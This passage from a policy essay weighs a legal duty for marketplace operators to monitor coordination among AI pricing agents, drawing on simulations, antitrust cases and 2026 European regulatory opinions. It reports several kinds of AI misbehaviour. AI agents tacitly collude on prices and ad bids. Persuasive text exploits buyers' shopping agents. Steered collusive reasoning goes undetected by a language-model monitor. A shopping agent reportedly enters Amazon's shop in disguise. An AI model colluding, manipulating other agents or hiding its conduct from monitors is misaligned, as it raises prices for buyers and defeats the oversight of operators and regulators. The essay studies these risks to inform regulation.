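The fee takes €20 from the margin on every extra sale, so undercutting gains a seller €250 instead of €1,000. The punishment for undercutting also gets weaker. Competing sellers pass the fee on to buyers and earn the same as before, while colluding sellers earn less, so a return to competition costs each seller €1,000 a round instead of €2,000. But the gain falls by three quarters and the punishment only by half, which makes collusion easier to sustain.

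This result differs from the first table, where a fee per unit favours competition, because Eisfeld's platform chooses the size of its fee. If sellers collude, it can raise the fee and take much of what they extract from buyers. A growing platform may still prefer competition because low prices attract new buyers. An established one keeps many of its buyers even at high prices, so Eisfeld expects it to tolerate collusion more readily. Fixed membership fees and profit shares do not affect how easily sellers can collude in this model, although a profit share still gives the platform a reason to help them collude.

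Contract terms can also give an operator a reason to favour collusion. According to Schlütter (2020), in *Managing Seller Conduct in Online Marketplaces and Platform Most-Favored Nation Clauses*, a platform normally wants its sellers to compete, but this can change if it forbids them to offer better terms elsewhere. *The Impact of Platform Most-Favored Nation Clauses on Seller Competition* explains why such a clause can stabilise collusion. Colluding sellers can afford a higher commission, but if collusion breaks down, they no longer can, and they leave the platform. Each seller therefore has more to lose by undercutting the others, because it would lose the platform's customers as well as the high price.

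These results all come from models and simulations. They identify which operators deserve closer attention, but they do not show that any particular marketplace protects its sellers' high prices.

### When agents coordinate on their ad bids

Sellers' agents can also coordinate against the operator. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated two Q-learning sellers that each chose a price and a bid for one sponsored position. Buyers either looked only at that position or compared both products. When all buyers compared both, the agents charged about $1.70, above the competitive price of $1.47.

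The top position became more valuable as more buyers looked only there. Competing sellers would bid more for it and pass the cost on to buyers. The learning agents instead settled on lower bids, and when enough buyers looked only at the top position, the agents' prices fell below the competitive level. Buyers therefore gained from coordination, but only compared with a market in which sellers bid up the price of the position. In the same model, buyers would do even better if the platform gave the position away at random and sellers competed on price.

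Zhao and Berman find that the platform can gain too, because lower prices increase sales and therefore commissions, but this depends heavily on how much sales grow. Suppose a platform takes 15 percent of a €20 price and earns another €2 per sale from ads, for a total of €5 per sale. If the agents cut ad spending to €0.50 per sale and lower the price to €18.50, the platform earns about €3.28 per sale. Sales must then rise by more than half for it to break even.

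In the simulations, raising the minimum bid for an ad did not help a platform that was losing money this way, because the agents coordinated on low bids even more. Showing sellers each other's bids made little difference. Raising the commission did recover some of the income, and prices stayed lower than under competition.

Zhao and Berman checked whether real prices fit this pattern by collecting data on more than two million products from Amazon searches for 2,382 keywords between April 2024 and April 2025. Heavier use of pricing algorithms was associated with lower prices where buyers tended to look at few products, and with higher prices where they searched further.

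The data fit the model but are weak evidence that agents coordinated on bids. Zhao and Berman had no list of sellers that use algorithms, so they counted a seller as an algorithm user if its price moved closely enough with the market average. A change in costs shared by sellers would also make prices move together. Their data included suggested bids for each keyword but not what each seller bid, and they acknowledge that the analysis is correlational.

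### Rankings that reward manipulation

The operator and the sellers can harm buyers together even if neither reacts to the other. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) studies buyers who let an AI agent choose for them. These agents tend to favour products near the top of a list. In a benchmark Affonso cites, Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half 77 percent of the time. The operator decides the order, while sellers write descriptions that appeal to the agent and pay for better positions.

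Affonso simulated six sellers and a platform that learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, and repeated this 100 times. The measure was consumer surplus, here the quality of the chosen product minus its price:

| Who learns to exploit the buyer's agent (Affonso) | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Only the platform | −27.0% |
| Only the sellers | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

If the two effects simply added up, buyers would lose 17.4 percent. They lose more than twice that because each effect strengthens the other. When the platform ranked by quality, better sellers had higher margins and could spend more on their descriptions, so persuasive text mostly promoted good products. When it ranked by payment, sellers of poor products could buy the top position and use the same techniques there.

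In a further test, Affonso fixed the weight of payment in the ranking. Sellers' manipulation still helped buyers when that weight was two thirds, but it cut consumer surplus by 69 percent when only payment counted. The harm must begin somewhere between the two, but the reported results do not show where. Affonso also modeled the buyer's agent as a formula with biases taken from other research, not as a language model that could notice manipulation or receive an update.

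Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion, although the platform and the sellers profit from the same weakness without observing or responding to each other's strategies. A screen that compares sellers' prices would not detect it, so the operator would have to examine its own ranking.

### Operators that set the price or trade themselves

An operator is even less reliable at policing coordination when it does the coordinating. In 2015, Uber passenger Spencer Meyer sued the company's co-founder, Travis Kalanick (*Meyer v. Kalanick*). Meyer argued that each driver had agreed to charge the fares set by Uber's app, knowing that the other drivers had done the same. That would make Uber the hub of a price-fixing agreement among competitors.

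In March 2016, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York found the claim plausible enough to proceed. But an appeals court held in 2017 that Meyer had agreed to arbitration when he registered with Uber. The arbitrator ruled for Uber in 2020, and Rakoff refused to overturn the award that August. No court held a trial on whether Uber's pricing amounted to a cartel.

RealPage is a software vendor rather than a marketplace operator, but the case against it shows how a shared tool can favour high prices. Hillenbrand and colleagues describe a feature of the software called a "governor". The Justice Department alleged that the governor passed on a higher calculated rent in full but replaced a lower one with an average that included earlier, higher values. If the calculated rent fell from $2,000 to $1,800, for example, a landlord might see $1,900.

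The settlement the department proposed in November 2025 lets RealPage keep the governor if it treats price increases and decreases alike and users can set it themselves. The settlement also restricts the use of competitors' confidential data and provides for a court-appointed monitor. Hillenbrand and colleagues consider the standard for the governor too narrow, because a tool can raise prices even when it treats increases and decreases alike.

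Google runs the software that publishers use to offer ad space, the exchange that auctions it, and tools that bid on advertisers' behalf. It also sells ad space on its own sites. Texas and other states alleged that, in a programme called Project Bernanke, Google lowered or removed the second-highest bid from its own buying tool, so that publishers received less, and used the savings to win other auctions. Google denied wrongdoing. If the allegation is correct, the exchange's owner was also bidding on behalf of rival advertisers, and the publishers who lost money depended on it to detect the practice.

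In September 2026, a US court let Google keep the exchange and chose to regulate its conduct instead. The European Commission had fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for favouring its own exchange and ordered it to end its conflicts of interest. The Commission's preliminary view was that only a sale of part of the business would end them. That November, Google proposed product changes but no sale. Rules of conduct leave the motive in place, so their value depends on whether an outsider can check the auctions.

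Some marketplaces also sell their own products. Courthoud finds that such a platform can lead other sellers to set high prices while taking most of the profit itself. But in Bisceglia's model, where the platform sells a private label, a cartel among the other sellers leads the platform to lower both its fees and its own price. If the products are similar enough, even the cartel's members end up charging less. A platform's role as a seller is therefore a reason to examine its conduct, but does not establish that buyers are worse off.

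### Pricing tools that the marketplace supplies

Amazon and other platforms give sellers tools that change prices automatically. Hillenbrand and colleagues point out that a platform that charges a commission has a direct incentive to keep prices high. An independent vendor of these tools has a similar incentive, since profitable clients keep their subscriptions.

In their experiment on the design of such tools, 966 people recruited online wrote pricing rules on a dashboard, in 483 competing pairs. Prices could range from 2 to 10, and the average market price with a plain dashboard was 3.43. A warning about price wars raised it by 0.70. A message recommending that both sellers use tit-for-tat, with a button that filled in the rule, raised it by 1.85. A neutral chatbot had no reliable effect.

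Prices still rose when only one of the two sellers had seen the warning or the button. Hillenbrand and colleagues tested the rules from the first game against rules by people who had used the plain dashboard. The warning raised the price by 0.33 and the button raised it by 0.63. Much of the button's effect evidently came from pairing sellers who had both received it, as happens on a marketplace that offers everyone the same tool.

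The experiment exaggerates what a platform could gain, because its buyers always bought one unit, however high the price, while some buyers on a real marketplace would leave. Under that assumption, a platform charging a commission would have earned 54 percent more with the button. The participants were also not professional sellers, although their task resembled that of a small merchant setting up a repricing tool.

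Requiring a person to approve each rule would not solve the problem, because people wrote all the rules in this experiment. A better safeguard is to test the tool before recommending it. Hartline and colleagues suggest that platforms such as Airbnb and eBay may want to recommend only algorithms that would not expose them to accusations of price fixing. Their audit of a seller's regret could be used as the test.

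### Stock exchanges that police their own members

Stock exchanges have faced this conflict for longer. Since 1934, US law has required them to enforce rules on their members, who bring them most of their trading.

The best-known failure was at Nasdaq in the 1990s, when the NASD, a membership organisation of brokers and dealers, still ran the market. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛. The gap between investors' buying and selling prices was therefore at least 25 cents, when it could have been as little as 12.5. For an investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares, the difference was $125.

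Newspapers reported the finding in late May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen sharply increased their use of odd-eighth price quotes, and the gap between their buying and selling prices fell by nearly half. In 1996, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the NASD had failed to enforce its rules against dealers. The NASD moved regulation into a separate subsidiary and promised to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years.

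The large American exchanges have since become for-profit companies. Dealers no longer own them, and shareholders lose money if investors stop trusting the market. But the firms that trade most are also the exchanges' best customers. In 2013, the Chicago Board Options Exchange paid $6 million to settle SEC charges that it had failed to police abusive short selling and helped the member firm under investigation draft its reply to the SEC. The failures began in 2008, when the exchange's members still owned it, so the conflict does not come from the profit motive alone.

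Exchanges can pay FINRA, a non-profit regulator, to watch trading for them. The New York Stock Exchange did this from 2010 and took much of the work back in 2016. Whether or not an exchange outsources this work, the SEC can inspect the exchange and fine it for weak enforcement. Most online marketplaces have no comparable supervisor, so copying only the exchanges' self-regulation would leave out important outside oversight.

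### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The Nasdaq case is the best evidence for letting outsiders examine a market's data. Two researchers found a pattern that the operator had not acted on, and publishing it changed prices within a day. But this is only one case, and the dealers were people who could read the news and worry about lawsuits. Publishing every bid would also help pricing agents learn to coordinate. An operator could instead give researchers confidential access and publish how many flags it raised, how many it investigated and why it closed the rest.

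Giving regulators direct access to data has also worked well. The Swiss competition commission used tender records to open its case against the See-Gaster road builders. ACER can compare the suspicious trading that its own software flags with what each energy exchange reports. If an operator must hand over complete data, it cannot prevent either kind of check, even if it has a reason to stay silent. The regulator also needs the operator's ranking rules and fees, because sellers' prices alone would not show whether the platform punishes price cuts.

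Most evidence on outside monitors comes from individual cases. PJM's monitor has published criticism more freely since it became a separate company, while SPP's internal monitor faced allegations of interference. No study seems to have compared prices under internal and external monitors.

Separating the surveillance staff from the business is easier to arrange, but it may achieve little if managers can still remove those staff at will, as they can at more than a third of the intermediaries in ACER's survey. For platforms that also sell, Courthoud simulated a stronger separation, between the division that sells and the one that runs the marketplace. It reduced the harm but did not fully restore competition when the platform charged a share of revenue, because the marketplace division still had an interest in the commission. On Nasdaq, trading costs fell by roughly another 30 percent after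 the SEC let investors' own orders compete with dealers' quotes in 1997, which supports changing the market's rules more than reorganising staff.

The evidence for auditing rankings and pricing tools comes mainly from experiments and simulations. An auditor could submit the same product at several prices and check whether a price cut reduces the seller's exposure, or give test users different versions of a repricing tool. Neither test requires proof that the operator intended to raise prices. The auditor would need access to the live system, because an operator could present a better-behaved version for the audit. The tests would also have to be repeated whenever the software changes.

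Eisfeld suggests capping platform fees, which would make undercutting more attractive to sellers in the model. There is no comparable evidence from real markets, and a platform could make up the lost revenue through advertising or membership charges. Eisfeld also proposes watching how prices respond when a fee changes. In the two-seller example, a €20 fee raises the competitive price from €60 to €80, while colluding sellers keep charging €100. A regulator could run this check on public prices, although sellers who aren't colluding might also leave their prices unchanged because they expect the fee change to be temporary.

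## The case for and against a general duty

EU energy exchanges must already look for manipulation and report it. A general duty would place a similar requirement on online shops, procurement platforms, ad exchanges and ride-hailing services, and would cover coordination among AI agents. The argument for it has five premises: coordination does real harm, the participants profit from it and won't report it, the operator sees most of it and can act at the lowest cost, the operator's detection methods are good enough, and the operator will use them honestly. The argument fails in any market where one of these premises is false.

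### How much harm is there?

Nobody has measured how often language-model agents coordinate outside the laboratory, so a general duty would impose definite costs to prevent a harm of unknown size. Coordination can also help buyers, as when an agency lowers what its clients pay for ads.

Courts have also deliberately tolerated tacit coordination. In *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, Chen (2026) quotes a US appeals court's 2015 remark that tacit collusion does not violate the Sherman Act "and probably shouldn't". The worry is that a ban would deter firms from responding independently to their rivals' prices, which is also how they compete.

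In their ICML paper, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) reply that this tolerance depends on tacit coordination being difficult and unstable, as it is among human managers. The law could safely ignore it for that reason, but the reason disappears if agents coordinate easily. Riemer and colleagues therefore think it is a mistake to hold agents to the same standard as executives.

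Laboratory evidence that agents coordinate easily would justify a ban only if they also do so outside the laboratory. A duty to look for coordination needs less evidence, because nobody can find out how common it is without looking. A law passed for this reason should require operators to keep and share data before it requires them to punish anyone, and legislators should review it if the data show little coordination.

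### Who else would report it?

Cartels often end when a member confesses, because competition authorities spare the first member to confess from a fine. This works only if somebody knows about the cartel and fears punishment. An owner may not know that its agent has learned to avoid price wars, and has nothing to confess if the conduct is lawful. Competitors outside the arrangement have little reason to complain, since they can also charge more.

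Buyers have a reason to investigate coordination, and some are well equipped to do it. A ministry that awards hundreds of contracts a year can screen the losing offers itself. For such a buyer, a separate duty on the platform adds little except access to log-in records. The case for a duty is much stronger where many small buyers each lose a few euros, or where a publisher loses money but never sees the bids.

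### Traders on several platforms

An operator sees only its own market. Suppose firms X and Y each make a product for €50 and sell it on two platforms. X charges €75 on the first platform and €90 on the second, while Y charges €90 on the first and €75 on the second. Each operator sees one seller undercutting the other, which looks like competition. Anyone with both sets of prices would see that each firm has the lower price on a different platform, which suggests that they have divided the platforms between them.

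Retaliation can also cross platforms. If X cuts its price on a platform where Y normally wins, Y can respond on one where X normally wins. Each platform's operator would then see only one of the two cuts, and so would miss the link between a cut and its punishment that distinguishes tacit coordination from similar pricing caused by similar costs.

Operators could pool their data, but exchanging clients' confidential prices with a competitor creates its own antitrust risk. A regulator can combine the records more safely, as ACER does for energy. Other markets would need a law assigning each principal and software vendor one identifier for use on every platform, and an authority with enough staff to use the data.

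The operator is not always the party that can detect coordination most easily. A vendor that bids for two rivals on five platforms already knows that it serves both, and each principal knows its own costs. If the duty falls on the operator alone, it has to infer what they could tell it. However, if only one platform monitors its traders, those with something to hide can move to a competitor, which is a good reason to put the same duty on all the platforms that compete in a market.

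### What a wrong suspicion costs

Riemer and colleagues doubt that monitoring after the fact can work. They steered agents' written reasoning towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and another language model could not tell the difference when it read the reasoning. Market data are harder to disguise, but most flags from a typical cartel screen are still wrong.

The resulting harm depends on what the law penalises. Suppose an operator pays a fine of €100,000 for each case of coordination it misses, and loses €5,000 in fees when it suspends a trader. If p is the probability that a flagged trader is coordinating, the operator saves money by suspending the trader whenever

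100,000 · p > 5,000

which is whenever p is above 5 percent. It would suspend some traders who are 94 percent likely to be honest. The trader's own loss, say €50,000, does not enter the calculation. If the operator had to compensate honest traders in full, the condition would become

100,000 · p > 5,000 + 50,000 · (1 − p)

and the threshold would rise to about 37 percent.

A duty to prevent coordination is hard to defend with present methods. But a screen for coordination that is too weak to justify suspending a trader can still justify questioning the trader or searching the log-in records. A duty to look, check and report needs much less accuracy, as long as the law does not punish an operator merely for missing something.

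### An excuse to exclude other companies' agents

An operator that profits from high prices may prefer not to find coordination. It may also be too eager to investigate agents that threaten its business. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), the French authority's full opinion on AI agents, describes a dispute of this kind. Amazon has blocked shopping agents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Perplexity. In October 2025, it demanded that Perplexity stop its Comet agent from entering Amazon's shop in disguise. Amazon argues that agents must identify themselves so that a site can monitor them and protect its customers' data and experience. Perplexity says that Amazon wants to protect its advertising income.

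In March 2026, a US court ordered Perplexity to stop making automated purchases on Amazon, but the order was on hold pending an appeal when the French authority published its opinion in July. Although the case is not about collusion, a legal duty to monitor agents would let every operator make Amazon's argument, including those whose real concern is that agents compare their prices with a competitor's.

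The duty has to be designed so that operators use it honestly. Abuse will be harder to hide if an operator must apply the same checks to its own agents, give the regulator its data and defend any suspension before an outsider. Small regulators may not be able to afford this supervision.

Even if all five premises hold, a legal duty is unnecessary where operators lose money from coordination among agents and would look for it anyway. The argument for a duty is strongest where others bear the loss.

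### Helping a cartel and failing to notice one

Operators outside energy and finance are already liable in the EU if they help a cartel. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings for makers of heat stabilisers for plastics. It collected their sales figures and mediated when they disagreed, but sold no stabilisers itself. The European Commission fined it €348,000, and the European Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2015. Under that ruling, an outside firm is liable if it intended to contribute to the cartel's aims and either knew what the members were doing or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk.

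A platform operator can be held responsible for helping its users coordinate. In the *Eturas* case, the operator of a booking system sent travel agencies a message about discounts and changed the software so that agencies had to take extra steps to offer discounts above 3 percent. The Lithuanian competition authority held the operator responsible along with the agencies.

This rule does not require anyone to search for cartels. An operator that unknowingly hosts two coordinating agents has not intended to contribute to a cartel, and if the agents merely react to each other's prices, there is no cartel to help. An operator that finds strong evidence of a cartel and does nothing is in a weaker position, particularly if it keeps supplying the tool that holds up the sellers' prices. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise operators not to look for evidence of coordination.

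The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, goes further. Its Article 8 rules out any general obligation on these services to monitor the information they store or to search for signs of illegal activity. Offers on an online marketplace are information that the platform stores for sellers, so a single member state probably could not impose a general duty on the platform, although new EU legislation could make an exception. Under Article 7, services that investigate voluntarily and in good faith do not lose their exemption from liability for users' content by doing so, but this does not excuse an operator's own part in a cartel.

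Other parts of the act would help with monitoring. Online marketplaces must collect traders' names, addresses, identity documents and payment details, unless the marketplace is a small business. Marketplaces do not have to ask which pricing agent a trader uses. The act probably does not cover ride-hailing services like Uber's, because the Court of Justice held in 2017 that Uber provides transport and not just an online service. If so, the act's ban on general monitoring would not protect Uber from a duty under national law.

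Under US antitrust law too, a marketplace may be liable if it joins or organises a price-fixing agreement, but not if it merely fails to notice one. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing methods that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data. Besides the ban on coercion mentioned earlier, it prohibits using or distributing such a method as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also makes it easier to start a lawsuit under the state's antitrust law, because a complaint has to make a conspiracy plausible but need not rule out that the firms acted independently. The plaintiff must still prove the conspiracy at trial.

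A 2025 New York law prohibits people from knowingly or recklessly helping landlords avoid competing, for example by operating software that coordinates their rents. RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department bars the company from making identical price recommendations to different owners in the same market, according to FBT Gibbons' *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins*. The settlement binds only RealPage. A marketplace that gives its sellers a repricing tool should pay attention to both the law and the settlement, but neither requires it to watch how sellers' own agents behave.

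### What European authorities said in 2026

The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, is cautious about new law. After receiving about 40 responses to its consultation, it made six recommendations, beginning with full use of the existing rules. If an innovation needs special measures, the authority prefers guidelines and other non-binding instruments, and it wants any new legislation to come from the EU. Respondents raised algorithmic collusion as a risk. According to *AI agents*, the authority's English account of its opinion, this could happen in online shopping if agents begin to take part in price negotiations. The authority does not recommend that marketplaces look for such collusion. It does recommend that large companies open their services to other companies' agents, which could conflict with a monitoring duty if operators used the duty as a reason to keep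 agents out.

The British regulators' joint statement of 30 October concerns personal agents, which act for individuals. The DRCF, the forum through which the four regulators cooperate, says the statement explains how existing law applies to these agents and what work is under way. In a follow-up letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market. Those expectations do not cover marketplaces that encounter the agents.

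One of the four, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has considered collusion more directly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* reports that the CMA sees a risk that agents will collude or exchange information even if the people behind them have no explicit agreement. The CMA is assessing whether its existing powers are enough, including its newer powers to set conduct rules for the most powerful digital firms. Without a new statute, the CMA might be able to use such a rule to require a large marketplace to monitor pricing agents, but only if the rule fits the purposes that Parliament set for those powers.

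The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September, could matter more for tacit coordination, although they are about when dominant firms unlawfully exclude competitors. Several firms can be dominant together, and the Commission says they need no agreement or structural link if tacit coordination lets them act as one. It says the growing use of algorithms "may lead to more findings of collective dominance", but acknowledges that it has rarely brought such cases.

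Suppose four battery owners supply 60 percent of the flexible power in a region, and their agents keep the price at €90. The Commission would consider whether the agents can arrive at a common way to coordinate, such as matching a visible price; whether they can see if one of them departs from it; whether a return to ordinary competition would be enough to discourage departures; and whether outsiders and large buyers are too weak to undermine the high price. The Commission notes that algorithms from platforms or other third parties can help even dissimilar firms coordinate, and that AI can make rivals' conduct easier to observe. Without contrary evidence, a joint share above 50 percent would indicate dominance.

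The owners would not have broken the law yet, because Article 102 prohibits only the abuse of a dominant position. If they jointly kept a fifth battery out of the market, that could be an abuse, and the Commission would not generally have to prove intent. A high price alone would be a question of exploitation, which the guidelines do not cover, although their test for dominance would still apply. The guidelines do not require the exchange to report any of this, but its records would show how quickly the agents reacted to one another.

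### Four ways to divide the responsibility

As an alternative to marketplace monitoring, Schwartz (2026), in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*, would make the users of pricing software responsible for that software. A gullible algorithm bases its price only on a rival's. In one of his examples, a bookseller on Amazon set its price at 0.9983 times a competitor's, while the competitor charged 1.270589 times the bookseller's. Each full round of updates raised both prices by about 27 percent, and the price of a book about flies reached $24 million.

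A seller that can predict how other sellers' pricing algorithms will respond can exploit them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon's Project Nessie predicted when other shops' algorithms would follow a price increase, then raised Amazon's price and kept it there if they followed. The FTC puts the additional profit at over $1 billion. In 2024 a court allowed the claim to proceed under the ban on unfair methods of competition, which does not require an agreement. Because this can happen without any intent by the other shops, Schwartz proposes a duty of care not to use software that is unreasonably easy to exploit.

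A merchant who can add a price ceiling or a check on their own sales can meet this duty at little cost. The duty does less about agents that are not easily misled. The agents in the experiments by Fish and colleagues considered their own profits and still avoided price wars. Those results make it harder to maintain Schwartz's view that independent collusion by sophisticated software was not yet realistic. Replacing every simple matching rule with a language-model agent could even raise prices.

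Riemer and colleagues would require an agent to be certified before it may make market decisions, and the firm would have to prove through tests that its agent competes. They report preliminary success in steering agents towards competitive prices but acknowledge that a comprehensive test does not exist yet. An agent's behaviour also depends on its rivals, so agents would have to be tested in combination. Twenty agents can form 210 pairs and 1,540 groups of three, counting those that include identical agents. A new version of one agent would mean repeating 20 of the pair tests and 210 of the group tests, and testing different instructions would add more. The firm could also change an agent's instructions after certification.

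Chen thinks scholars and regulators focus too much on whether algorithms behave like human conspirators. She would regulate three structural features: how far an algorithm commits a firm to a fixed strategy, which data it uses, and whether an outside company supplies it to competitors. A regulator could then restrict the use of rivals' confidential data without proving that anyone colluded. This approach suits marketplaces, since Amazon and eBay supply simple pricing tools themselves and can change their design. But these features also have ordinary uses. A rule that limits data about rivals' prices could prevent a seller from noticing that it should charge less.

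The framework by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute comes closest to placing a duty on the operator, but they make no policy recommendations. They identify who can act on each risk, which on a shared marketplace is often the body that sets the common rules. They also exclude cases where a person breaks those rules. A legal duty has to deal with such cases, because a principal that profits from coordination has a reason to withhold its agent's logs or misstate its vendor.

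These proposals would work better together than separately. Suppose a vendor sells one agent to ten rivals. A certificate could show that ten copies compete in a simulation, a data rule could keep the rivals' confidential prices separate, and the marketplace could check whether the agents still compete after an update. A duty of care would give each rival a reason to ask the vendor for these safeguards. But each measure adds costs, and the French authority notes that several companies already consider compliance costs high enough to favour established firms.

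### What a duty could contain

A general duty should apply only to markets with enough trade to justify the cost of monitoring. Suppose monitoring a market costs €300,000 a year, coordination occurs in 5 percent of years and raises prices by 10 percent, and monitoring prevents 30 percent of the overcharge. Buyers then save an average of 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.30 euros, or 0.15 cents, per euro traded, so the savings exceed the cost when annual trade is above €200 million. In a market with €20 million of annual trade, monitoring would save buyers only €30,000 a year. These inputs are invented, and a legislator would need real ones, but the calculation shows why the value of trade is a better threshold than the operator's number of employees. The threshold should apply to each market separately, because a large online shop may host thousands of small markets. Its operator could start by monitoring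 the biggest product categories.

The standard of care should be reasonable effort to detect coordination, not detection of every case. It could require a written assessment of how agents might coordinate under the market's rules, screens suited to those risks, qualified people to review what the screens flag, and records of why they closed each case. An operator would breach the duty if it never reviewed the flagged cases, but not if it missed a well-disguised arrangement after reasonable checks. The regulator could test the system by planting artificial bids in a copy of the data, which would also reveal whether the operator's records are honest.

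The threshold for reporting could be reasonable suspicion after a person has checked the ordinary explanations. In the earlier procurement example, a flag was right 31 percent of the time. Suppose the platform then finds that two flagged bidders logged in from the same office, which happens with 40 percent of colluding bidders but only 2 percent of honest ones. If this evidence is independent of the flag, the probability of collusion rises to about 90 percent, and the platform should report the case. Without the log-in evidence, it might only keep the flag on file and watch later tenders.

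Tacit coordination needs a different kind of report, because the operator may suspect a harmful pattern without suspecting that anyone has broken the law. The report could describe the pattern and the market rule that may encourage it without accusing anyone, much as American market monitors report design flaws. If operators could report only by accusing someone, they would either stay silent about lawful coordination or exaggerate it.

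An operator that reports in good faith also needs protection from lawsuits by the trader it reports, and the report should not count as proof that the operator knowingly helped a cartel. The protection should not cover deliberate falsehoods or the operator's own participation in a cartel. US banks have similar protection when they report suspicious transactions, but their experience also shows the danger of reporting too much. The US Treasury's financial crime unit received about 4.6 million such reports in fiscal year 2023. A marketplace regulator could discourage defensive reporting by publishing examples of weak reports and by not treating the number of reports as a measure of diligence.

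Traders' current rights depend on the kind of market. Under the Digital Services Act, an online marketplace that suspends a seller for illegal content or a breach of its terms must explain the facts and the rule it relied on, and say whether it used automated means. Unless it is a small business, it must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and it cannot leave the decision on them to software alone. The seller can then turn to an outside dispute body. These complaint rights apply to platforms that show users' content to the public, so a bidder on a platform for sealed tenders probably lacks them.

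A 2019 EU regulation gives business users of consumer platforms some similar rights, but it excludes ad exchanges, and the Commission has proposed to repeal it. For ride-hailing, the EU's platform work directive requires a human to decide whether to suspend a driver's account, but it does not protect a robotaxi company.

A general duty should close these gaps, at least for suspensions based on suspected coordination. The trader needs to know which orders caused the suspicion and which rule it supposedly broke, without receiving its rivals' confidential bids. Someone who did not take part in the original decision should review it, and an outside body should review it again if the trader still disagrees. These reviews should be fast, because a trader that earns €500 a day loses €15,000 during a 30-day appeal, even if it wins. Unless the operator can show an urgent danger, the trader should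 be able to keep selling during the appeal at prices that a person sets.

Giving a trader reasons for its suspension can conflict with keeping an investigation secret, since a cartel that learns of a report may destroy evidence. An operator can usually avoid the conflict by reporting first and leaving the trader active while the authority decides whether to search the trader's offices. If the operator has to suspend the trader at once, it can explain which marketplace rules the trader broke without revealing the report. A law that required immediate suspension after every report would prevent operators from leaving the trader active while the authority decides.
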